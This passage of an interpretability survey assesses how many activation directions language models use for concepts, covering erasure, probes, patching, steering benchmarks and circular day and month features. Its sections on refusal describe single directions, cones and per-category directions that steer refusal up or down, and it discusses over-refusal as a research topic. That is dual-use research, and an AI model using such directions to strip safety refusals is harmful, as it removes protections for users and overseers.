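Here μ is the mean activation and W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction. P projects onto the whitened differences between class means, and W⁺ undoes the whitening.

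In the two-coordinate example, the class means differ along (1, 0), because N has the same average in both classes. LEACE computes S by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, then subtracts S from the first coordinate, which turns (S + N, N) into (N, N). It reads the concept along (1, −1) but edits the activation along (1, 0). INLP uses (1, −1) for both steps, so it leaves part of S in the activation.

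To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common class. Removing extra dimensions can also hurt performance on other tasks. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites evidence that erasure methods delete information those tasks need.

The means of 18 classes can differ along at most 17 directions, so a count of 17 doesn't measure how BERT represents parts of speech. To find out whether the classes lie on a line or a circle, a researcher has to look at how the means are arranged inside the space they span.

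Making the class means equal can also leave information about the concept in place. Suppose the activations lie evenly around a circle and the concept is whether the two coordinates have the same sign. Both class means are at the centre, so LEACE removes nothing, yet the sign of the coordinates' product identifies the concept perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal means do not force a linear score's AUROC to 0.5, so even a linear score can remain somewhat informative.

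### Different subspaces for the same concept

Naowarat and colleagues evaluate an estimated subspace by training one probe on the activations inside it and another on the activations with the subspace removed. Retention is the first probe's accuracy, and leakage is the second's. A subspace captures a concept well if retention is as high as the accuracy of a probe on the full activations and leakage is no higher than that of always guessing the most common class.

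They compared five ways of estimating the subspace, with random directions as a baseline:

- the weights of a logistic regression probe;
- linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions with much variance between classes and little within them;
- the principal directions of the class means;
- the covariance between activations and labels;
- LEACE.

The study used separate data to estimate the subspace, train the probes and test them. Earlier erasure studies often used the same data for the first two steps, which guarantees that LEACE has no leakage.

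The text data were short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. BERT turned each biography into one vector. The speech data were recordings processed by HuBERT, a speech model, with labels for 39 phones (speech sounds) and for the speaker. The table gives retention, then leakage, in percent.

| Subspace | Gender | Profession | Phone | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
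| Random directions | 60.3 / 99.1 | 53.4 / 74.3 | 57.9 / 87.6 | 7.5 / 77.4 |
| Logistic regression | 99.3 / 98.7 | 77.7 / 63.8 | 87.0 / 85.6 | 47.3 / 63.0 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 99.3 / 99.0 | 76.0 / 63.0 | 82.5 / 86.0 | 48.8 / 63.6 |
| Class means | 99.2 / 58.2 | 72.2 / 29.8 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.1 / 54.3 |
| Covariance with labels | 99.1 / 58.6 | 72.0 / 30.0 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.0 / 54.4 |
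| LEACE | 99.3 / 58.6 | 76.0 / 30.0 | 82.6 / 29.6 | 48.9 / 54.4 |
| Ideal | 99.1 / 53.5 | 74.7 / 30.0 | 87.8 / 7.8 | 79.9 / 2.7 |

For gender, logistic regression and LEACE both have 99.3% retention, but leakage is 98.7% for logistic regression and 58.6% for LEACE. The two methods must therefore find different subspaces, and a description of one subspace's shape may not apply to the other. Naowarat and colleagues note that earlier studies of concept geometry mostly used estimators chosen for high retention.

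LEACE's retention is within 0.1 points of linear discriminant analysis's in all four columns because both read the same coordinates. Its leakage is the same as the covariance method's because both delete the directions along which the class means differ. Reading a concept with K classes takes at most K − 1 directions, and so does erasing it, but the two sets of directions usually differ.

The subspaces were not always specific to one concept either. A probe could predict gender with 73% accuracy from the LEACE subspace for profession, and erasing that subspace raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%.

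A small subspace can be enough to read a concept even when its directions are chosen at random. After fine-tuning BERT to predict professions, Naowarat and colleagues could read profession from a baseline of 28 random directions with 84.1% accuracy, the same as from the full activations. We would therefore learn little about 28 particular directions by finding that they suffice.

### Concepts with an open-ended list of classes

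Speaker identity was the hardest concept to capture in a subspace. The researchers estimated the subspace from 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others. With LEACE, probes identified speakers with 48.9% accuracy inside the subspace and 54.4% outside it, compared with 79.9% on the full activations. None of the other estimators did clearly better on either measure. LEACE's accuracy outside the subspace fell to the ideal 2.7% when the researchers estimated the subspace from the same speakers they used to train the probes, so the main problem was generalizing to new voices.

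They then estimated the subspace from 1,172 speakers and varied its size up to 768, the number of coordinates in HuBERT's activations.

| Directions in the speaker subspace | Retention | Leakage | Phone error after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| 200 | 73.8% | 15.4% | 13.2% |
| 300 | 75.6% | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 17.1% |
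| 700 | 79.0% | 3.7% | 36.6% |

Retention comes within five points of its maximum at 300 directions, but leakage takes 500 directions to come within five points of its minimum. The larger subspaces also hold much more than speaker identity, and a probe inside the 500-direction speaker subspace could identify phones with about 70% accuracy. Neither 300 nor 500 is a natural size for the concept. A study with 40 speakers could not have found either number, because 40 class means span at most 39 directions.

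### Truncating to a lower rank

Some studies reduce the rank of the activations, or of a matrix applied to them, and check whether accuracy holds. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, did this in Llama 2 7B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. They summed the weight matrices of the 80 attention heads most responsible for copying word meanings from earlier text. Applying the summed matrix to activations raised accuracy from 47% to 80% on word arithmetic tasks such as Athens − Greece + China, where the result should be closest to Beijing. A second matrix, built from heads that copy exact spellings, helped with changes of form such as "code" to "coding".

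Both matrices have full rank, but keeping only their 256 largest singular values did not reduce accuracy. This suggests that 256 directions are enough for all the word relations tested, and one relation may need far fewer. The measure is easy to satisfy, since the answer only has to be the nearest among the words in the task. Projecting onto 256 random directions typically changes squared distances by only about 9%, so a random projection of the transformed activations would be a useful control.

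Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, tested probes that distinguish rhetorical questions from requests for information. For difference-in-means probes, using the first 64 principal components instead of the full activations changed AUROC by less than one point. They did not run this comparison for trained probes, but used 64 components for those too, reasoning that the remaining components hold little variance.

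The result for the difference in means does not hold for trained probes. Suppose two classes differ by 10 along a first direction with standard deviation 10, and by 2 along a second direction with standard deviation 1. The difference in means puts nearly all its weight on the first direction, so dropping the second lowers its AUROC only from 0.77 to 0.76. The best linear probe weights the second direction heavily, and dropping that direction lowers the probe's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.76.

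The study also found that probes trained on Twitter questions and on Reddit questions had cosine similarities of only about 0.2 to 0.4 with each other, though each reached an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on the other dataset. On the Reddit data, the Reddit probe ranked questions that structure a long argument highest, while the Twitter probe ranked short retorts highest. One direction is enough to read the label in each dataset, but the label seems to cover several things.

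### How the amount of data changes k

Each extra direction gives a probe more information but also another weight to estimate from a limited number of labels. When labels are scarce, the best number of directions to use, k, can be much smaller than the number that carry the concept. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, worked out this trade-off mathematically and tested it on Pythia language models, using principal components from pretraining text to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With 2,000 labelled reviews, the models with more pretraining did best with fewer components. With a larger labelled set, accuracy kept rising with k. With about 100 labels, the best k was high again, which they attribute to the task depending little on the leading components. Corrupting some of the training labels lowered the best k across several datasets. The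 number of directions a concept appears to occupy in a model can therefore depend on how many labels the researcher has and how accurate they are.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Confidence Manifold* that language models represent the correctness of an answer in two to eight dimensions. They recorded activations for correct and incorrect answers to 817 questions in 11 models, chose directions that covary with correctness, and trained probes on the first k. In every model, the best k was between 2 and 8. In GPT-2, AUROC fell from 0.76 at three directions to 0.62 at 32. They argue that if correctness were spread over many directions, adding directions would at worst make no difference. But extra directions can hurt even when they carry some signal, because the probe has to estimate their weights from the same few labels. Repeating the experiment with several times as many questions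 would show whether the best k changes.

Their simplest classifier also assigns an answer to whichever class mean is nearer. The boundary between two means is flat, so the classifier reads a single direction, which is built from the two to eight components.

Removal methods are also sensitive to sample size, in their case because the researcher has to estimate the direction to remove. Jin and colleagues simulated data with 1,024 independent coordinates and defined the concept as the sign of the first, so removing that one direction erases the concept. After they projected out the estimated difference in means, a new probe had an AUROC of 0.88 when the estimate came from 100 examples and 0.57 when it came from 8,000. With 100 examples, the estimated direction has a squared cosine of about 0.06 with the true one, so the projection leaves 94% of the true direction's squared length. With 8,000,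 it leaves about 17%. Estimation error may explain why Shah and colleagues could still detect harmfulness after removing a probe's direction, since they had only ten harmful prompts per category.

### What a successful probe can miss

A probe can also succeed by learning something other than the concept. If the same words occur in the training and test data, a probe for nouns and verbs can memorize which words are nouns. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task in which researchers give each word a random label and train the same probe on those labels. High accuracy on the control task means the probe has enough capacity to memorize. To check an estimate of dimension, researchers can repeat the sweep over k with random labels. If accuracy on the random labels keeps rising with k, some of the extra directions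 on the real task may be helping the probe memorize.

A more flexible probe can read a concept from fewer directions, or read one that a simpler probe can't. If the concept is whether one coordinate has a large absolute value, a linear probe may fail however many directions it uses, while a probe that can square its input needs only one. A dimension estimated by decoding therefore always depends on the type of probe.

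A model may not use everything that a probe can read. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how well the model still predicted hidden words. LEACE had little effect until layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, although earlier work had found that probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, but it removed hundreds of dimensions, so it is hard to attribute the damage to the loss of part-of-speech information.

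## How many directions it takes to change behaviour

To find out how many directions affect a model's output, researchers change the activations along k directions while the model runs and measure how its behaviour changes.

### Rank sweeps and their controls

Besides steering, a common intervention is activation patching, which copies part of the activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model answers a question correctly after a clean prompt and wrongly after a corrupted version of it, with activations h_clean and h_corr. If P projects onto k directions, the patched activation is

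h = h_corr + P(h_clean − h_corr).

The recovery rate is the share of the accuracy gap between the two prompts that the patch closes. In a rank sweep, the researcher repeats the patch for increasing k and takes the dimension to be the smallest k at which recovery levels off. As with probes, the result depends on the order in which the researcher adds the directions.

The usual control is a random subspace of the same rank k. It is easy to beat because, on average, it contains only k/d of the squared length of the difference between the two activations. For k = 73 and d = 4,096 that is 1.8%, so the random patch is about 13% as long as the full one. If the output responds linearly, the average effect of the random patch is 1.8% of the full effect. A stricter control also scales the random change to the same length as the change under test.

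The count also depends on which behaviour the researcher measures. Suppose a later unit in the running example adds up an activation's coordinates along u₁, u₂ and u₃. Moving a distance of 1 along any of the three raises the output by 1. Moving the same distance along the diagonal (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)/√3 raises it by about 1.73, the largest increase any direction gives. Three perpendicular directions change the output, but one is enough to set it to any value. One direction is also enough for any other behaviour that is a single number and depends linearly on the activation, however many directions the activations use for the concept.

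A behaviour with several outcomes is more informative. If a model placed the seven days of the week around a circle and chose the day nearest in angle, moving the representation along a line through the centre would reach only two days, while moving it freely in the plane would reach all seven.

### MAxBench and concepts with many values

Appapogu and colleagues designed MAxBench, released in September 2026, for concepts with many values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. For each value, such as "lion", GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences ending in the value, and the researchers recorded the activation just before that word. They compared ten methods of representing a concept, including single directions, flat subspaces and curves.

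To test a flat subspace, they drew random points from it,

s = Lz + b,

where the columns of L are k perpendicular directions and z holds k independent normal values with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The offset b is the average activation for the concept. They replaced the model's activation h with (1 − α)h + αs, where α sets the strength of the intervention, and let the model answer an unrelated prompt. They used five test prompts and 30 random points for each.

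Another language model gave the answers three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, reading fluently and following the prompt. A fourth score from 0 to 2, for diversity, measured how evenly the answers covered different values of the concept. The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of the four, so one low score pulls it down sharply. The table gives the scores for the concept of days.

| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
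|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.86 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| Single direction, difference in means | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Single direction, trained | 0.98 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 0.73 |
| Five flat-subspace methods with an offset | 1.77–1.81 | 1.76–1.84 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.70–1.72 |

The subspaces beat the single directions in every model, but only the subspaces had an offset, so this result alone doesn't show that days need several directions. Varying the rank separates the effect of the extra directions from that of the offset. Appapogu and colleagues tried ranks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, stopping at 4 for days. In Gemma 3 1B, the subspace methods' scores were nearly flat across ranks, with a slight rise for some concepts, so one direction with an offset did almost as well as 16. Setting the offset to zero lowered the scores in all four models, and the researchers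 attribute most of the subspaces' advantage to the offset.

The single directions were also at a disadvantage because the sampling rule draws each point's position along the direction from a normal distribution centred on zero, which puts about half the points on the side away from the concept.

As a control, the researchers scattered points in all directions around the concept's average activation. Averaged over the six concepts, the control scored 1.39 in Gemma 3 1B, against 1.54–1.59 for the subspace methods and 1.04 for the difference in means. In the other three models it scored only 0.31–0.63, while the subspace methods scored at least 1.17. This suggests the directions matter more in those models, but the control's noise may not match the subspace methods' noise in energy. With the same σ, random noise in 4,096 coordinates is 32 times as long as noise in four. Llama's fluency score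 fell to 0.64 under this control, compared with at least 1.72 for the subspace methods, so the noise may have been too large. A random subspace of rank k, with the same offset and σ, would be a better comparison.

The flat sweep does not show that days are one-dimensional either, because the benchmark rewards varied answers and does not test whether a researcher can select a particular day. The intervention can leave part of the original activation in place and weakens as the answer proceeds, so some of the variety can come from the model itself. In Gemma 3 1B, the control with noise in all directions scored 1.53 for diversity, while the subspace methods scored 1.49–1.55. A curve fitted through the average activations of the seven days scored 1.93 in Gemma 3 27B, the highest of any method, and 1.71 and 1.73 in Llama and Qwen. One number is enough to specify a position on that curve, but the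 curve spans more than one direction.

### Patching the directions that carry a task

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, studied how a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. For each of 34 factual relations, such as country to capital, they gave Llama 3 8B prompts with 12 examples followed by a new question. They also used corrupted prompts, which kept the format but broke the pattern, for instance by shuffling the answers.

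To find the subspace, they computed the covariance between the last token's activation in layer 30 of 32 and the output vector of the correct answer. The output vector is the one the model uses to score that answer's first token. They then kept the smallest number of directions that accounted for 98% of the sum of squared singular values. This is a variance-threshold rank applied to a covariance between two sets of vectors. The main experiment used 73 directions. The number fell from 69 to 61 as they added data for the estimate, and ranged from 68 to 74 when they varied the number of examples in the prompt.

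| What the researchers patched | Directions | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| The estimated subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything outside it | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |
| The whole activation | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |

The model's accuracy after the clean prompts was 66.0%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the same rule gave 45 directions out of 3,584, and patching them recovered 83.7% of the gap. The researchers also tried to make the model answer according to a different relation by replacing the component in the estimated subspace. This succeeded in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same rank, 3.3% for a subspace from an unrelated task and 2.5% with no intervention.

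These results are strong evidence that the subspace matters, but weaker evidence about its dimension. Tang and colleagues patched only a subspace of the rank that the 98% rule selected, so a much smaller one might have recovered as much. They acknowledge that the number depends on the threshold and the estimation method, and that the data don't determine an exact true rank.

No single control clearly matched both rank and energy. The random subspace matched the estimated one in rank but probably not in energy, for the reason given above. A separate test matched energy instead, by adding noise of equal length inside the subspace, outside it or in all directions. With noise about twice as long as the activation, accuracy fell to just over 20% for noise inside the subspace but stayed at about two-thirds for the other two. The noise inside the subspace was spread over 73 directions and the noise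 outside it over 4,023, so the noise inside had about 55 times as much energy per direction. Noise of the same length in a random 73-dimensional subspace would match both rank and energy.

The subspace is also larger than the relations require. The average activations of 34 relations span at most 34 directions, even without centring, so a subspace of 61 to 74 dimensions must include variation within relations, such as differences between answers. Each patch came from a clean run on the same question, two layers before the end of the model, where the model may already have computed the answer. The patch could therefore transfer the answer along with the rule. Patching from a clean run on a different question about the same relation would distinguish the effect of the rule from that of the answer.

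Their translation experiment supports this reading. The prompts paired English words with either French or Spanish translations, and the model had to infer the language. The class means for the two languages differ along one direction, yet the 98% rule gave 92 directions. Patching those 92 recovered 40.5% of the gap, compared with 72.0% for patching the whole activation. Most of the 92 probably distinguish the translated words.

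The remaining directions were sometimes useful. One test transferred the effect of the examples into a run without examples. With one example, the component outside the subspace gave 39% accuracy, compared with 51% for the component inside it and 55% for the full model. With 12 examples, the figures were 58%, about 66% and 75%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the subspace carries most of the recoverable signal.

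### Is refusal one-dimensional?

Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal, but this does not rule out other directions with the same effect, as the summing unit illustrates.

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for directions that mediate refusal. Gradients measure how the output responds to small changes in the activation. The search found several such directions, and also cones of them. A cone contains every direction obtained by adding a few basis directions with non-negative weights. In a cone that mediates refusal, these mixtures work as well as the basis directions do.

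A cone of several dimensions can exist even if the later layers read only one direction. For example, four perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 0.45 with the direction that the later layers read. Any mixture of them with non-negative weights then also has a cosine of at least 0.45, so it also raises refusal. The number of dimensions in the cone would then reflect how weak an effect the researcher accepts.

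Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that perpendicular directions can interact when a researcher intervenes on them. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are coordinates along two perpendicular directions, and a later unit outputs the amount by which x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, and zero otherwise. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 has no effect if x₁ is 0, but increases the output by 1 if x₁ is 1. The researchers therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which covers linear and non-linear effects, and found refusal directions that meet it. These directions are better evidence for several mechanisms than the cones are.

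In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed a different matrix, the changes in Llama 3 8B's activations during safety training. They found one dominant direction that governs refusal and several smaller ones that represent features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories. The smaller directions promote or suppress the dominant one, so several directions can influence a single decision.

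Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of request. These included hate speech, help with crimes, requests that lack necessary information, requests the model has no means to carry out, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Each direction was the difference in mean activations between 32 prompts from the category and 32 benign prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between the directions for different categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to zero.

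Sampling error could produce low cosines between categories, but repeated estimates for the same category had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. Some of the repeated samples overlapped. For example, two sets of 32 drawn from the 47 hate-speech prompts must share at least 17. However, the larger categories had equally high averages with less overlap, so the differences between categories are very likely real.

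Joad and colleagues then steered three models along each direction. Their test set had 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, and the unsteered models refused half of each. In Gemma, strong steering along any of the 11 directions raised refusal to 92–100% for harmful prompts and 93–100% for benign ones. Rates that close to 100% can hide differences, so the sweep over weaker strengths is more informative. There, refusal of harmful and benign prompts again rose together, although the directions from non-safety categories reached saturation more slowly. The one exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, where steering left the rates almost unchanged, at 50% and 47%.

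The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. Another language model sorted Gemma's refusals of 25 harmful prompts by the reason given. When steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as human, Gemma cited a lack of ability in every refusal. The direction for incomplete requests mostly produced complaints of missing information (76%), while a general safety direction produced only safety or ethical objections. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3 8B, where the direction for requests that treat the model as human most often produced safety objections (48%).

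### Variance counts for mistaken refusals

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared justified refusals with over-refusals, in which the model declines a legitimate task, such as translating a sentence about a poisonous gas, because the text looks harmful. In Llama 3.1 8B, they counted the principal directions needed to capture 80% of the variance in each group's activations. Over-refusals needed more directions than justified refusals throughout the middle layers. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.41 at layer 17.

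The variance behind the higher count comes from everything that differs between the refused prompts, including the task. The over-refusals came from translation, sentiment analysis, question answering and code-breaking, and in the study's measurements, activations in the middle layers group mainly by task. Four well-separated groups produce three strong directions whether or not the model refuses, so the higher count is not enough to support Maskey and colleagues' interpretation that over-refusal spans a larger subspace, which a single direction cannot capture.

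A more direct approach would take the difference between refused and answered prompts within each task and count how many directions those differences span. With four tasks, there could be at most four. The study does report that these directions vary between tasks, which is better evidence for more than one dimension than the 80% counts.

### Many directions in the geometry, one in the effect

The two sides of the refusal debate can both be right because they count different things. The cosines between categories show that the average activations for different kinds of refusal lie in different directions, but steering along almost any of these directions changes the refusal rate in much the same way.

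One way to make the second count precise is to estimate the rank of a table with a row for each steering direction and a column for each measured behaviour. In Joad and colleagues' results, the two main columns, the refusal rates for harmful and benign prompts, rise together, so the table has close to one dimension. Adding columns for the reasons given for refusing would raise the rank, because Gemma's refusals mostly cited inability, missing information or safety, and describing a mixture of three reasons takes two more numbers. With 25 prompts per direction, those columns would be noisy, but the 100% figures are too extreme to be sampling error.

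The claim that refusal is one-dimensional therefore holds best for whether the model refuses. It fails for how the model refuses, and the independent directions in Wollschläger and colleagues' study suggest that even whether it refuses may involve more than one mechanism. Consistent with this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found that all types of refusal shared a small core of features, while each type also had features of its own.

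### Different vectors with similar effects

Venkatesh and Kurapath's claim that many steering vectors have the same effect is also a general objection to counting directions by their effects. In the summing unit, only a vector's component along the diagonal matters, so two vectors of length 1 that each have a cosine of 0.48 to the diagonal raise the output equally, even if their cosine to each other is −0.54. Infinitely many vectors share that effect, so counting the directions that produce it does not measure how many directions the concept has.

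They tested five traits in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they wrote 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and computed two steering vectors, the mean difference and the first principal direction. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. They steered with each vector, scored the outputs with trained classifiers, and compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. They treat values below 0.2 as negligible. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and d was 0.19. The largest d across both models and all five traits was 0.25.

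These small values are weaker evidence of equivalence than they seem. With 100 test prompts per condition, the number in their main perturbation test, d has a standard error of about 0.14, so a value of 0.19 is compatible with anything from −0.09 to 0.47. The reported d values also compare the two steered conditions with each other, not with the unsteered model. If steering moved sentiment by only 0.2 standard deviations, the two vectors would have similar scores because neither had much effect. The sign of a principal direction is arbitrary, so a cosine of −0.54 could equally have been +0.54 unless the researchers fixed the sign in some other way.

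Venkatesh and Kurapath also separately added each of 50 random perpendicular directions to each steering vector. For seven of the ten combinations of trait and model, the average size of d was 0.08 to 0.19. With 100 prompts, chance would give about 0.11, so most of these differences are indistinguishable from zero. The other three averages, for sentiment in both models and politeness in Llama, were 0.24 to 0.29. However, the random directions had length 1, and a mean difference in activations can be much longer. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 to a steering vector of length 10 turns it by only 6 degrees, so similar behaviour would be unsurprising.

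When the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector, it changed Llama's raw output scores 54–84% as much as steering itself did, and the change was larger still in Qwen. The trait classifiers may not detect such changes, since a text can change in many ways without becoming more or less formal. Two vectors with equivalent effects on one trait score can therefore have different effects on the full output.

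Some trait scores also differed noticeably. When Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering on prompts like those used to build the vectors, adding a perpendicular direction gave d values of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to higher classifier variance, but d divides by the standard deviation, so a noisier classifier would normally make d smaller for a given difference.

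## The shape of the cloud of points

A covariance matrix does not contain enough information to determine whether two directions carry a single two-dimensional concept or two separate concepts, or how many coordinates are needed to locate a point on a curved set.

### Three clouds with the same spectrum

The table describes three ways to draw a point (x, y).

| Cloud | How to draw a point | Average of x²y² |
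|---|---|---|
| Circle | pick an angle θ at random; set x = √2 cos θ and y = √2 sin θ | 0.5 |
| Independent | draw x and y separately from a normal distribution with variance 1 | 1 |
| Either-or | toss a coin to choose one coordinate, draw it from a normal distribution with variance 2, and set the other to 0 | 0 |

In all three clouds, x and y have variance 1 and covariance 0, so the spectrum is (1, 1) and the participation ratio is 2, however much data the researcher collects. The true spectrum in the running example would still be 25, 9, 2 and 997 ones if the scores a and b came from any of these clouds.

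The clouds differ in how the size of y depends on x. On the circle, y is small when x is large. In the either-or cloud, y is exactly zero whenever x is non-zero. In the independent cloud, x gives no information about y. The average of x²y² reflects these differences, but x²y² is a product of four coordinate values, and a covariance matrix contains only averages of products of two.

### One concept or two

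Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a point, in one or more dimensions, to each input in some set, such as all inputs that mention a weekday. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

- a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b);
- the distribution is a mixture of two parts that do not overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them.

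A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift does this. The circle is irreducible, while the independent and either-or clouds each reduce to two one-dimensional features. A normal distribution is always reducible because its principal directions are independent, so the running example has three one-dimensional features.

Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example of independent features, and dog breeds, each with its own direction, as an example of a mixture. Whether a representation counts as irreducible depends on the inputs as well as on the network. If a dataset mentioned only places along one curved coastline, latitude and longitude would no longer be independent, and the same representation could count as irreducible.

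Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so the researchers measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another, and it is zero when they are independent. For a two-dimensional feature, the test works as follows:

1. Centre the points and scale them so that their root-mean-square length is √2.
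2. Clip them to a 6 × 6 square and divide it into 40 × 40 cells.
3. For each of 1,000 rotation angles, compute the mutual information between the two coordinates from the share of points in each cell.
4. Take the lowest value.

The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a thin strip:

M(f) = max over v and c of P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²]),

where f is the point, v is a direction, c is an offset and ε is 0.1. A numerical search over v and c finds the best strip. If a feature is a mixture, a strip through the part where b is zero holds many of the points. For the three clouds in the table, the index is 22% for the circle, 8% for the independent cloud and 53% for the either-or cloud.

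A low mixture index and a high separability index together suggest an irreducible feature. In the researchers' synthetic tests, an irreducible cloud had a mixture index of 18% and a separability index of 2.68 bits, compared with 64% and 0.37 bits for a mixture and 8% and 0.12 bits for a separable cloud.

The separability index is biased upwards when there are few points, because chance makes some cells fuller than others. For two independent normal variables, this grid gives about 0.12 bits instead of zero with 10,000 points, and roughly 0.7 bits with 1,000. The index is therefore suitable only for comparing features with similar numbers of points.

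### Circles of days and months

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search a network for such features. An autoencoder with a large dictionary tends to represent a circle by many similar directions spread around it, because with only two, both would have to be active on nearly every point. The researchers grouped similar dictionary directions into clusters, reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time, and applied the two tests to planes formed by neighbouring principal directions.

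In GPT-2, the reconstructions placed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles, and in Mistral 7B they formed circles for days and months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal directions, while the first measured how strongly the feature was active. Since the circle grows with that strength, the full shape is closer to a cone.

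The plane containing the day circle scored 0.95 bits for separability and 47.5% for mixture. Seven equally common points at the corners of a regular heptagon would score 1.95 bits and 29%. The cone may explain part of the gap, because points near its tip lie close to the centre of the circle and so fall inside any strip through the centre.

Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, the day, month and year clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th when the researchers multiplied the two indices. When they combined the indices another way, the month cluster fell to 105th. The researchers had already identified these clusters by eye, and they do not know why they found so few other interpretable ones. The tests can therefore help check a candidate, but a high score alone doesn't show that a cluster represents a meaningful concept.

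### Does the model use the circle?

Engels and colleagues asked models 49 questions such as which day is two days from Monday, and 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about what guessing would produce, although it also represents days and months as circles. A circular representation therefore does not guarantee that a model can use it to calculate.

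The researchers then changed the day or month in the activations of the two larger models. They reduced the activations to five principal directions and trained a linear probe to map them to points on a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, for example, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle and set everything outside the two-dimensional circular subspace to its average. In the early layers, this changed the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer with activations from a prompt about the new day or month, and usually more than replacing all five principal directions.

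A good fit by the probe would be weak evidence for a circle. Seven centred means span at most six dimensions, so if the five principal directions mainly separated the days, a linear map from them could reproduce on average five-sixths of the variance of any arrangement of seven points, in any order. The intervention's success is better evidence because it used only two directions.

Intervening on the circle found without day labels also shifted Mistral toward the new answer. At layer 8, the original answer's score minus the new answer's averaged −2.01 after an intervention in the sparse autoencoder's plane, compared with −2.58 for a probe trained directly on the questions. At layer 6, the layer-8 probe had almost no effect (0.03), but the autoencoder plane still gave −2.32. This makes it less likely that the circle is an artefact of the probe.

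They also moved the activation to a grid of positions inside and outside the circle. Mistral's favoured answer depended on the angle, as expected if the model uses the two directions together. In another test, phrases for very early on a given day shifted the activation along the circle towards the previous day, and phrases for very late shifted it towards the next day. The position on the circle therefore represents time within the week as well as the name of the day.

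These results are stronger evidence for a two-dimensional concept than the statistical indices, which do not involve the model's output. Engels and colleagues considered defining dimension by intervention, as the rank of the smallest subspace that, when patched from one prompt into another, always makes the model output the first prompt's answer. They did not adopt this as their main definition because it requires a chosen set of prompts, which rules out an automatic search.

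The shape found for one concept may also come from a related concept. In their arithmetic study, Kumar and colleagues compared six named shapes with a smooth curve that had no repeating pattern. A torus or a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the value) fit best in all 338 of the most strongly supported comparisons. The researchers then removed the directions of related concepts and fitted the shapes again. The evidence for a shape grew in 19% of 1,330 cases, and they call these shapes owned. It stayed the same or shrank in the other 81%, and they call these shapes inherited.

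Inheritance is expected when one quantity determines another, as 3 × 7 determines the last digit of 23 × 17. Inherited shapes can still matter to the output, and intervening on them changed it about as often as intervening on owned shapes. Intervening on the shape alone, which spans at most five dimensions, kept about 61% of the effect of intervening on the probe's full subspace, which had a median rank of nine.

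### Counting coordinates from distances

Many methods estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points, because a small piece of a smooth curve or surface is nearly flat. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco et al., 2017) introduced the best known of these methods, TwoNN, which uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

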